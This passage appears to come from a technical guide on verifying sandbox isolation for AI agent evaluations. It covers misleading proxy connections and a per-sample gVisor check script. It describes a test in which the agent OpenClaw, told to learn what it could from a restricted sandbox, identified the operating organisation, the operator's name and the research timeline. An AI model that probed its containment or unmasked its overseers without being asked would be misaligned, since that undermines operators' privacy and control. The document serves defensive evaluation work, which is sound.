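A successful connection can also be misleading. In some Hawk sandboxes with access to the whole internet, the proxy accepts each connection before it contacts the destination, so every port appears open. Only a response from the server itself shows that the program reached it.

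Blocking connections also doesn't hide who runs the sandbox. AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox that could initially reach only internal proxies for language models, and asked it to learn what it could. The agent identified the organisation, inferred the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the research. Some of this came from domain names in the network configuration and certificates, which a connection test wouldn't examine.

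#### Running the checks for every sample

Checking one container doesn't cover the rest of an evaluation, because samples can have different settings and machines. Inspect can run a setup script in each sample's default sandbox before the agent starts. For a task that requires gVisor, the script could contain:

```bash
uname -r | grep -q gvisor || exit 1
```

The evaluator should first run the script under runc, where it should fail, to confirm that a failure stops the sample. Other containers in the sample need their own checks, and the harness can save all the results with the score.
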